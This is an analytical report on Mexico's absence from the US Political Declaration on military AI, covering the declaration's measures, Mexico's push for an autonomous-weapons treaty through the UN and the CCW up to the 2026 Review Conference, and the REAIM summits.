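# Why Mexico stayed out of the US Political Declaration on military AI

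## What did the US Declaration ask of states, and who joined it?

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (the US Declaration) is a set of non-binding guidelines on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States launched it in February 2023 at a summit in The Hague, revised it that November, and asked other governments to give it their political support by endorsing it. By the end of 2024, 58 states had done so. Mexico had not, although it borders the US and is active in UN talks on autonomous weapons, where it is seeking a treaty.

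The strongest evidence of Mexico's absence is a list of states from 13 November 2023 in the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a launch statement with the same title as the declaration. It names 45 states alongside the United States: 36 in Europe, Türkiye or the Caucasus, four in Africa, four in Asia and the Pacific, and Canada. None is in Latin America. Roughly a dozen more states joined by the end of 2024. The counts for those months give only totals, which do not by themselves rule Mexico out, but no known announcement by the US or Mexican government records a Mexican endorsement.

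### Terms and forums

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most states accept something close to this wording, but states have not agreed on a definition after more than ten years of talks, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. China, Israel, Russia and the US want to keep the word "lethal" in the definition. Most other states want it removed, partly because it could exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy property.

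Humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions to spare civilians. These principles bind every state, whether or not it has signed anything about AI.

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for autonomous weapons that would require people to keep real control over decisions to use force. It also lacks an agreed definition. Bruun and colleagues report that some states hold that humanitarian law already requires such control, while others hold that the necessary human involvement depends on the context of use. In 2025 most states in the Geneva talks accepted a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The US argued that control and judgment are useful guidance but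 not existing legal requirements.

A political declaration creates no legal duty, unlike a treaty, which UN documents usually call a "legally binding instrument". A government that endorses a declaration and then ignores it may lose credibility, but it does not break international law by doing so.

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly in two places. The Group of Governmental Experts under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) meets in Geneva and decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, decides by vote. In December 2025 the full Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with opposition from the US and Russia, either of which could have blocked it under the Geneva rule. Such resolutions are not treaties, but states could use the Assembly to negotiate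 one, and a binding text would probably be easier to adopt there, according to Just Security's February 2026 analysis, *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

### The ten measures

The US Declaration is an American text that other governments could accept or decline, and it belongs to neither forum. The November 2023 version has ten measures, lettered A to J. The most detailed guide to them is Steene and Jenks's (2023) commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, took part in developing the declaration, while Chris Jenks is a law professor and US Army legal adviser who did not. They say they aim to promote the declaration, so their commentary is better evidence of what its sponsors meant than of how well the declaration works.

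The Declaration covers much more than the treaty debate over autonomous weapons. All ten of its measures use the term "military AI capabilities", which includes weapons but also software that helps commanders make decisions, systems that combine intelligence data, and programs for payroll, recruitment and promotion.

Measure A asks endorsing states to ensure that their armed forces adopt the principles and put them into practice. Measure B asks them to take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to keep the use of AI within international law. A legal review is a check on whether a weapon's use would be lawful, normally done before the weapon enters service. Steene and Jenks treat legal reviews as one such step, alongside training in the law of war and procedures for reporting violations. Measure B also asks states to consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians.

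Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence applications, including weapons. Steene and Jenks identify the model as the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, which requires senior-level review before formal development of an autonomous weapon and again before fielding, with some exceptions. Measure D, under which states should "minimize unintended bias", derives from one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The drafters chose "minimize" because nobody can eliminate bias, and "unintended" because a military may want some kinds. A promotion system, for example, might deliberately favor officers with language skills.

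Under Measure E, personnel should exercise appropriate care. Under Measure G, those who use an AI system or approve its use should have enough training to understand what it can and cannot do. The training is partly meant to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without thinking about it.

The remaining measures are about engineering. A state's own defense personnel should be able to audit a system's data sources, methods and documentation (F). Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses (H). It should be rigorously tested throughout its life, and if it keeps learning, it should be monitored to make sure it has not lost its safety features (I). States should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways (J). The strength of the tests and safeguards should depend on how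 bad a failure would be.

Endorsing states also pledge to carry out the measures, make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about implementation, and keep meeting. They may refine the measures or add new ones. They promise to promote the measures elsewhere "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects in other fora". On its face, then, the text did not require a government to stop supporting a treaty in Geneva or New York.

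The declaration's omissions are at least as relevant as its contents to a state that wants a treaty. It bans no weapon and no use of a weapon beyond what the law already forbids. It provides for no inspections, no common format for reports, no body to judge compliance and no penalty for noncompliance. Even the audits in measure F are internal, and Steene and Jenks say explicitly that people outside a state's defense establishment need not be able to perform them.

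The Declaration also does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". Its nearest equivalents are a "responsible human chain of command and control" and the "context-informed judgments" that trained personnel should make. It defines autonomy as a system operating without further human intervention after activation, which is close to the usual description of an autonomous weapon, and it treats such systems as something to test and supervise. A state could field an autonomous weapon and satisfy all ten measures if it could use the weapon lawfully. This was deliberate, as one of the goals in the US fact sheet was to preserve states' ability to develop and use military AI responsibly.

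### From the February text to the November text

According to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*, the first version contained about a dozen "best practices", including that governments should keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. Few states endorsed this version. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, the previous year's edition of the yearbook chapter, explain that the US then revised the text to broaden its support. Some governments had been reluctant because they read the nuclear clause as legitimizing nuclear weapons, since a rule about who decides to use them can seem to accept that someone may. The November text drops the clause, so the clause alone cannot explain why any state stayed out after that date.

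Smaller changes broadened the declaration in some places and narrowed it in others. The opening paragraph that the U.S. State Department published in February required AI in armed conflict to comply with humanitarian law. The November text extends this to all military use of AI and all applicable international law. But under the February text, states were to apply the measures "across the life cycle" of a system, while the November text calls for them only "at relevant stages". The drafters also changed the term "best practices" to "measures", which still have no legal force.

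### How many states endorsed it

Endorsements came quickly at first and then slowed. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. The revised text is dated 9 November in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. On 13 November the State Department listed 45 endorsing states besides the US, and on 22 November *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), an article from the Pentagon's news service, put the number at 47.

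The number of states that had joined reached 54 in March 2024 and, according to Palayer and Bruun, 58 at the end of December 2024. The counts are not perfectly comparable because officials were inconsistent about whether to include the US, but this changes the total by only one. Paul Dean, a senior US arms control official, spoke both of "54 partners" besides the US and of 54 countries altogether at a May 2024 briefing (U.S. State Department, *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean*, 2024).

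Dean also said that the group had members from every UN regional group. For Latin America and the Caribbean, this was recent. The Dominican Republic was not on the 13 November list, but CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) includes it among the endorsers by late March. Mexico's absence in November 2023 was therefore normal for its region, and became slightly less so over the following months.

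The endorsing states held their first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. The University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* reports that 161 representatives from 60 countries took part, some online, and that one state endorsed the declaration during the meeting. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) divides the countries into 46 that had endorsed the declaration, including the US, and 14 observers that had not endorsed it.

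The participants set up three working groups for the coming year. The US and Bahrain took "assurance", which covered defined uses, testing and safeguards. Canada and Portugal took "accountability", which covered training, care and auditable documentation. Austria, at first without a partner, took "oversight", which included legal reviews, the role of senior officials and bias. American officials presented the Pentagon's toolkit for responsible AI as an example of how to turn the principles into procedures. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said the purpose was for governments to discuss practical problems of implementation with each other. The full group planned to meet again in 2025.

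### What became of it after 2024

Instead, the process stopped. Just Security dates this to the change of administration in 2025 and mentions only the one plenary. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (Horowitz and Kahn, also February 2026) likewise refers to the declaration's capacity-building as work "previously done" and suggests that other countries might take it over. Neither article reports that the US or any other endorser formally withdrew. The declaration seems dormant, with its endorsements intact but nobody running it.

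This fits the rest of American policy under President Trump. In October 2025 the US voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI that it had previously supported, arguing that it could lead to a global regime with centralized control over the technology. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 sets "any lawful use" as its limit on AI. A month later the US did not endorse the outcome of the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the summit series where it had launched the declaration. In June the president called on the armed forces to adopt AI faster, as ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported.

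The administration has not entirely dropped the idea of human involvement. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But that is an understanding between two governments, and China had not endorsed the declaration when Dean spoke in 2024.

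Endorsing the Declaration would have made Mexico part of an active group only from about November 2023 to January 2025. After that, the United States had abandoned its own project, so Mexico's continued absence needs little explanation.

### Not endorsing is not the same as refusing

States were listed only if they actively endorsed the Declaration. A government's absence from the list does not by itself show whether it told Washington no, studied the text and took no further action, or never gave it serious attention.

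Mexico had the opportunity to join. When the US launched the declaration, Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, said the US welcomed engagement with any interested country, and in May 2024 Dean repeated that the group was open to new members. No known public record shows that the US approached Mexico in particular, that Mexico declined, or that Mexico attended the March 2024 plenary. Mexico could have been one of the 14 observers, since Breaking Defense does not name them.

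Palayer and Bruun write that China, India and Israel took part in the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul and decided not to join its outcome document. There is so far no comparable evidence that Mexico considered the US Declaration and refused it. The record shows only that Mexico has not joined, like about 135 of the 193 members of the United Nations.

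## What treaty does Mexico want, and how has it pursued it?

Mexico wants a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and keep the rest under human control. Mexico had this aim before the US issued its Declaration. In 2021, Mexico, Brazil and Chile gave the expert group in Geneva a joint paper listing elements of a framework that could lead to a legally binding instrument. Mexico has since added detail in two submissions to the UN Secretary-General, one on autonomous weapons in May 2024 and one on military AI generally in 2025.

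### What the treaty would contain

Mexico's 2025 submission, *Contribución de México al informe del Secretario General*, calls for a ban on weapon systems that cannot distinguish military from civilian targets, cannot apply the rule of proportionality to collateral damage, have no mechanism for canceling an attack that proves improper, or cause unnecessary suffering. The treaty would also guarantee meaningful human control over critical activities and include effective mechanisms for implementation, monitoring and accountability. Mexico does not specify whether monitoring would mean inspections, written reports or a new international body. Any of these would go further than the US Declaration, which leaves all checking to the state that owns the system.

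Mexico's 2024 submission, published in the United Nations' collection of governments' views, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), has the same four bans in fuller wording. A weapon would have to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and also active fighters from those who are out of the fight, such as the wounded. The mechanism for canceling or suspending an attack would have to work when the target is clearly not military or has special protection. Mexico also wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that are "not sufficiently understandable, predictable or explainable", an idea missing from the 2025 list. Mexico more likely shortened the list than dropped the idea, since the 2025 submission dealt with all military AI and gave autonomous weapons only part of the space.

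The 2024 text is also the better guide to what Mexico means by meaningful human control. People would limit where and for how long a weapon operates, and they would approve decisions with enough understanding of the situation. The weapon could not change its mission parameters without human verification. People would monitor it constantly and be able to stop and deactivate it during operation. The human decision would have to be "substantive and not merely nominal", which would presumably rule out giving an operator two seconds to approve each target on a screen.

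Parts of Mexico's proposal need more work before they could become law. Mexico lists "limited or no human control" among the essential elements of an autonomous weapon, but it also wants to permit some autonomous weapons if humans have meaningful control over them. Read strictly, the definition leaves almost no autonomous weapons that could meet that condition. Mexico answered in 2024 that states do not need an agreed definition to make progress on regulation. Its proposed bans are also narrower than those of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people. Neither of Mexico's lists includes that prohibition.

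The bans rest on the same principles as existing humanitarian law, and Mexico itself describes part of its aim as reiterating existing prohibitions. The main addition is that a reviewer would have to examine whether the weapon's own technology can make the necessary distinctions, if Mexico's wording is taken literally, whereas under existing law the question is mostly whether a commander can use the weapon lawfully in given circumstances.

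Mexico defended its insistence on a treaty in 2024, arguing that treaties provide a commitment and certainty that other instruments do not, that only treaties give all states a truly equal part, and that they prevent a patchwork of national rules. The US Declaration is one government's text, so it fits badly with what Mexico wants. But Mexico does not reject every non-binding text. In November 2022 it was in the first group of states to endorse a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, according to the country profile *Mexico*.

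### A worked example: a munition that nobody can recall

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose one carries a camera and software trained to recognize armored vehicles. Before launch, its operator sets a search area of five kilometers by five and a time limit of 30 minutes. The munition has no radio link, so nobody can choose its target or call it back after launch, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

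The munition fails Mexico's test most clearly because its operator cannot cancel an attack. If a school bus stops next to a tank ten minutes after launch, the attack may become unlawful, and the operator cannot stop it. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, but it chooses the specific target and fires within seconds or minutes of choosing it. The munition's operator chooses only a type of target and an area to search.

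Whether the munition meets the distinction requirement depends on its software. If the software reacts to any large vehicle, it cannot tell a bus from a troop carrier, and the munition fails. If it recognizes tanks reliably, the munition passes for objects. But software trained on the shapes of tanks would not recognize a crew trying to surrender, so the munition would probably still fail under the 2024 wording.

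Whether the munition meets the proportionality rule depends on whether the technology or the commander must apply it. The software does not estimate how many civilians are near the tank or judge whether their deaths would be excessive. The munition therefore fails if the technology itself must be able to apply the rule, as the 2025 wording suggests. A more lenient reading would let the commander make the assessment before launch, for example by choosing a stretch of empty desert and a short time limit. The difference matters because hardly any existing weapon could pass the strict reading, but Mexico has not said which reading it intends.

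The ban on unnecessary suffering applies to the warhead, and an ordinary explosive charge would comply with it. But a weapon that fails any one test is prohibited, so a state that had joined Mexico's treaty could not field this munition.

A state that had endorsed the US Declaration could probably still field the munition. In a legal review, its lawyers would ask whether the munition has any lawful use, and attacking tanks in an empty desert would qualify. Senior officials would have to oversee the program. Engineers would have to define the munition's uses, document its data and test it, and operators would need training in what it cannot recognize. These requirements might well lead a careful government to redesign or cancel the weapon, but each government would decide for itself. New Zealand, which later joined Mexico in proposing treaty talks, points out in the United Nations collection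 that states have no common standards for weapons reviews and no duty to share the results.

The hardest part of the US Declaration for this munition to satisfy is measure J, on safeguards against failure. Measure J gives deactivation only as an example of a safeguard, so a state could argue that the 30-minute limit and a fuse that then disarms the warhead are enough. The measure is also mainly about systems that behave in unintended ways, whereas a munition that hits a tank beside a school bus has done what its designers intended.

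If the manufacturer adds a radio link and an abort button, the munition passes Mexico's cancellation test and easily satisfies measure J, although the doubts about distinction and proportionality remain. An armed force would object that an enemy can jam the link, and jamming is one reason for giving munitions autonomy. The manufacturer could instead program the munition to break off its attack when it detects a red cross. This might pass the cancellation test, since Mexico does not specify that a person must do the canceling, but it would not satisfy Mexico's separate demand that people be able to stop the weapon during operation.

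### From Belén to the General Assembly

The United States launched its declaration on 16 February 2023. Eight days later, Latin American and Caribbean governments meeting in Costa Rica issued the Belén Communiqué, which called for the urgent negotiation of a treaty with both bans and regulations. Mexico took part in the conference and has cited its support for the communiqué in both of its UN submissions. Governments plan such conferences months ahead, so the communiqué was almost certainly not a reply to the US declaration. It shows that Mexico and its neighbors were already committed to a different kind of agreement when the US first presented its text.

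Mexico then turned to the General Assembly. It says it promoted and co-sponsored resolution 78/241, which the Assembly adopted in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons and report on them. By May 2024, Mexico was willing to pursue regulation outside the CCW. It said it went to the Assembly because membership there is almost universal, discussions had become fragmented across forums, and the problem needed more visibility. It hoped the process would become "a catalyst for negotiating and adopting an effective regulatory framework".

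In April 2024 Austria hosted a conference in Vienna called "Humanity at the Crossroads", and Mexico endorsed the chair's final report. In December the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/62, which Mexico says it also promoted and co-sponsored, by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Mexico also backed the call by the Secretary-General and the ICRC to negotiate a treaty by 2026.

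The United States and Mexico both voted for the two Assembly resolutions, while Russia voted against both. Washington was actively seeking endorsements for its declaration at the time. Neither resolution opened treaty negotiations, so the US could support more discussion while believing that no new treaty was necessary.

That changed in 2025, when the US voted against that year's resolution. It also voted against the next one, in the First Committee on 29 October 2026. The 2026 text called on the parties to the CCW to move to negotiations, and the committee approved it by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The five opponents were the US, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

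### Back to Geneva

Mexico never left the CCW, and from 2025 it put much of its effort there. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that the expert group had been working since 2024 under a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The mandate left open whether the result would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair drafted the elements and revised them from session to session.

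In September 2025 Mexico was one of 39 CCW parties on whose behalf Brazil delivered the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). They considered the chair's draft unfinished but good enough to serve as a basis for negotiations, and said they were ready to move toward negotiations within the CCW. The group included Austria, France and Germany, but not the US.

A month later Mexico repeated the point in the First Committee. Its *Intervención de México en el debate temático sobre armas convencionales* (2025) called the chair's draft a solid basis for fulfilling "the mandate of concluding an instrument" and added that the outcome must be legally binding. This was a broad reading of the mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument.

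Mexico has not explained why it gave the CCW another chance after arguing for the General Assembly. One obvious attraction is the CCW's membership. The Netherlands, in its own 2024 submission to the United Nations, preferred the CCW because all the relevant actors in the field take part in it. A treaty that the US and Russia had helped to write would constrain the states most likely to use these weapons, but either country could block it.

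The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting. The agreed elements include several that Mexico had asked for. 日本時事新聞 lists limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation, and a statement that responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. Much of the rest resembles the US Declaration, including a responsible human chain of command and steps against bias and automation bias. In the article's paraphrase, states should be able to stop or disable a weapon "where feasible", which might allow munitions that cannot be recalled. The ICRC complained that the group had restated general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on what to prohibit. A ban on unpredictable weapons, which Mexico had proposed in 2024, had wide support but is not in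 the final text.

### The seven-state proposal and the 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh, in November 2026, had to decide what the expert group would do next. In October, Mexico joined Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand and Panama in proposing treaty negotiations. Under their plan, the expert group would meet in Geneva for 25 days over three sessions in 2027, then submit a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A protocol is a separate treaty under the CCW that binds only the states that join it. The CCW has five, one of which bans blinding lasers.

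The seven asked for a mandate and a deadline, with the September elements as the starting point. Their proposal did not include Mexico's four bans or any others. In a working paper of 13 November, they argued that states should settle the remaining disputes in negotiations rather than hold another round of discussion.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the CCW committee, had meanwhile proposed a slower schedule. It set out 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

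The US proposed a non-binding text. In a working paper of 4 November, summarized by 日本時事新聞, it argued that states could apply such a text without waiting for ratification and update it more easily as technology changed. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. These arguments resemble the case for the US Declaration, which the same administration had let lapse. Mexico values treaties because they are harder to change or abandon, so the two governments disagreed about whether that difficulty is an advantage.

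| Plan | What the expert group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico and six other states | Draft protocol | 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's compromise | Draft protocol | 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Decision of the Review Conference | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

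The conference ran from 16 November until after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report in Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

Løvold, who plainly favors a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). By his account, a clear majority had backed a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline that Mexico wanted. On Friday the text on the screen proposed a "framework protocol", then a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the instrument without that presumption. At about 2 a.m. the text still contained "negotiate" and a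 reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone.

The 128 parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed to AFP (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The decision goes slightly further than the previous mandate because the expert group must now write an instrument, not only its elements. The group must also recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. But the group works by consensus, so Russia or the US can block that recommendation in 2028, as they blocked the mandate in 2026.

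Mexico could also seek a treaty outside the CCW, as it did when it belonged to the core group of states that promoted the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. But the US, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and in its October 2025 statement Mexico deplored the decisions of several other states to withdraw.

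## What has Mexico said and done about "responsible" military AI?

In its 2025 submission on military AI to the UN Secretary-General, which also lists its proposed bans on autonomous weapons, Mexico objected to one use of the word "responsible". It wrote that while there is no clear international law and no multilateral consensus, nobody should read the term as tacit acceptance of the use or development of autonomous military capabilities enabled by AI. It added that the principle of responsibility must be tied to legality and accountability.

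This passage is the closest Mexico's known statements come to criticizing the US Declaration, which has "Responsible Military Use" in its title. But Mexico did not name the declaration or the REAIM summits, which also have "Responsible" in their name, and it wrote the passage more than a year after the US opened the revised declaration to endorsement. The passage is good evidence of how Mexico viewed such texts by 2025, but weaker evidence of why it did not endorse one in 2023.

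### The objection to "responsible"

Mexico gave its reasoning in two sentences, so part of this explanation is inference. Calling one use of a weapon responsible assumes that some uses are acceptable. If governments agree on how to use autonomous weapons responsibly before they agree on whether and when such weapons are lawful, they have partly settled the legal question without negotiating it. A state that fields an autonomous weapon could then cite its testing, training and senior-level reviews as proof of responsible behavior. Some governments had a similar complaint about the nuclear clause in the first version of the US Declaration.

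Mexico wants to change the meaning of "responsible" so that a person is legally accountable for what a weapon does. The US Declaration mostly treats responsibility as good practice, such as taking care, documenting systems and training the people who use them. Spanish makes it easier to connect the two meanings because *responsabilidad* can mean legal liability as well as responsible conduct. Elsewhere in the submission, Mexico wrote that responsibility for the use of force must never pass to a machine, and that decisions to deploy, activate or override an armed system must rest with people who are legally responsible for them.

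Mexico's objection concerns autonomous capabilities, not all military AI, and it applies only as long as law and consensus are missing. Mexico itself uses the word in the same submission, where it asks for protocols to ensure the "ethical, explainable and responsible" use of AI in logistics and information management. In October 2025 it also backed the UN's norms of responsible state behavior in cyberspace, which are not binding but which UN members adopted by consensus. Mexico can evidently accept voluntary rules about responsible conduct. It seems to object when a smaller group of states writes the rules and the subject is autonomous weapons.

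Supporters of the US Declaration could make a strong argument from its wording that it already ties responsibility to law. Measure B asks states to keep their use of AI within international law, and a clause says that endorsing the text does not prejudice talks elsewhere. But Mexico is concerned about how others will interpret a political text, and that clause does not stop a government from arguing later that new law is unnecessary, as the US did in 2026.

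### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

Until 2023, governments discussed military AI in the CCW, mainly as a question of autonomous weapons. According to the Stockholm institute SIPRI, the agenda then widened, with a first UN Security Council meeting on AI that July and new forums such as REAIM. Mexico takes part in the wider discussion, but it asks governments not to "fragment" it and says autonomous weapons must be an integral part of it. Mexico did not explain what would go wrong otherwise, but one plausible worry is that governments would agree on easy subjects such as training and testing, present this as progress on military AI, and leave autonomous weapons to the CCW in Geneva, where the consensus rule lets any state block a decision.

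Much of what Mexico wants for military AI in general resembles the US Declaration. Mexico's submission calls for transparency, shared good practices, help for states with less capacity, rigorous testing and safeguards. It goes further than the Declaration by asking for comprehensive governance frameworks, meaningful human control throughout a system's life cycle, and action to keep the technology from non-state actors. It also argues that risks begin with design and development, so rules that cover only deployment would come too late.

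Mexico concedes that military AI has benefits. It says AI could help coordinate logistics, predict risks and reach affected people in peacekeeping and disaster response. AI could also strengthen border monitoring, provided that automatic decisions do not perpetuate discrimination, and help predict and respond to cyber incidents. Mexico accepts that AI could "under certain conditions" make operational decisions in command and control more efficient, because it can process more data than people can. Those decisions would have to stay under meaningful human control, especially when they involve force.

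Mexico addressed the First Committee on 27 October 2025. In that statement, *Intervención de México en el debate temático sobre "Otras medidas de desarme"*, it called it imperative to avoid "a narrative of benefits" of AI for purposes of war. It also responded to a common argument for autonomous weapons, that they could protect civilians by selecting targets more accurately. Mexico said this argument reaffirms a vision of more efficient militarization when governments should be preventing conflicts. It encouraged research on AI that would improve compliance with humanitarian law, direct aid in conflicts or support UN peace operations.

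The two statements are mostly consistent if Mexico judges military AI by its purpose. Mexico welcomes AI that helps deliver food or supply peacekeepers and distrusts claims that AI makes fighting better. The statements are harder to reconcile on command and control, because in the submission Mexico praises AI for supporting strategic decisions in real time, which is clearly a benefit in war. That praise is also in tension with Mexico's statement in the same submission that the goal should not be to make the military machine more "efficient". And a more accurate targeting system arguably improves compliance with humanitarian law, so Mexico needs to explain why it would fund AI that improves compliance but reject the case for more accurate targeting. Mexico would probably answer that accuracy does not guarantee human judgment, but the speech does not include an answer.

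The speech is harder to reconcile with the US Declaration than the submission is. Measure B's passage on protecting civilians is close to the narrative that Mexico told governments to avoid, and the REAIM summit texts contain the same idea.

### The Hague, 2023

The Netherlands organized the first REAIM summit, with South Korea as co-host, in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), which also announced a Global Commission to clarify how to define and govern military AI. The summit produced the Call to Action, a separate text from the US Declaration.

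The Call to Action has 25 points and places few demands on participants. In the text published by REAIM, they stress the "paramount importance" of responsible use and commit to work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions. They recognize that personnel should understand the systems they use, that AI could reduce harm to civilians, and that a state that adopts it too slowly may end up at a military disadvantage. They also invite states to write national strategies. The text does not mention autonomous weapons, a treaty, or humanitarian law by name.

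*Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, counts 57 states that endorsed the Call to Action, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. Twenty other countries attended but had not signed by the end of the summit, for reasons Courthouse News called unclear. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023) should show whether Mexico endorsed. Accounts of the summit by journalists and researchers name only some of the states involved and do not mention Mexico, so they don't establish whether it attended or endorsed.

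If Mexico endorsed the Call to Action, it was willing in early 2023 to support a text about "responsible" military AI, and its later objection to the word would be a poor explanation for its absence from the US Declaration. If Mexico stayed out of both, it may have objected to the word before its first known written objection.

### Seoul, 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024 with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Reuters reported that 96 countries sent government representatives (Lee, in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*). The summit produced the Blueprint for Action, which was again non-binding but more specific. The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) reproduces its 20 paragraphs and puts the number of supporting countries at 61.

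Several parts of the Blueprint are close to Mexico's views. Its supporters affirm that military AI must comply with humanitarian law and that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", a line that Mexico's submission nearly repeats. They call for appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgment and control over the use of force. They also say that humans must keep control of decisions on using nuclear weapons, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal" of a world without them. That qualification answers the complaint that requiring human control legitimizes nuclear weapons.

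Other parts of the Blueprint would suit Mexico less. It says that AI can bring greater precision and efficiency, and that work on responsible AI does not hamper research and innovation. It calls for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" to governance, but not for a treaty. It also acknowledges the US Declaration by name, in a list that includes the CCW's expert group and resolution 78/241, which Mexico co-sponsored, and describes all these efforts as complementary. A state could therefore support the Blueprint without endorsing the US Declaration, but it would be treating the declaration as a legitimate part of the same work.

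It is unclear whether Mexico supported the Blueprint. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reports the South Korean foreign ministry's total of 61 supporting countries but names only nine. Mexico is not among the nine, but it could be one of the 52 unnamed countries. Attendance alone would not show that Mexico supported the text, since China took part in the ministerial dialogue and then declined to support it.

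One document does connect Mexico with the Seoul summit. Mexico belongs to MIKTA, an informal group with Indonesia, South Korea, Türkiye and Australia. In a joint statement to the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, MIKTA (2024) credited South Korea with organizing the summit and mentioned a regional REAIM workshop that Türkiye hosted in May.

This is thin evidence, because groups of this kind routinely thank their members for hosting events, and the statement was about emerging technologies and chemical weapons. It does not endorse the Blueprint. It does show that Mexico was willing to be associated with polite words about REAIM a few weeks after the summit. Mexico also accepted the phrase "appropriate human involvement", which is weaker than the meaningful human control it asks for when it speaks alone. South Korea, Türkiye and Australia had already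 endorsed the US Declaration, so a joint text had to be acceptable both to states that had endorsed it and to states that had not.

### A Coruña, 2026

Mexico's position is clearer for the third summit, which Spain hosted in A Coruña in February 2026. The outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, has no legal force either. It contains 20 principles. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) lists some of them: human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing, training, and sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security".

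Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 signed on 5 February. The list of signatories in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later grew to 45. Mexico is not on it, though some other countries that support a treaty are. Reuters did not name the 85 countries, so Mexico may have attended and declined to sign, or may not have attended.

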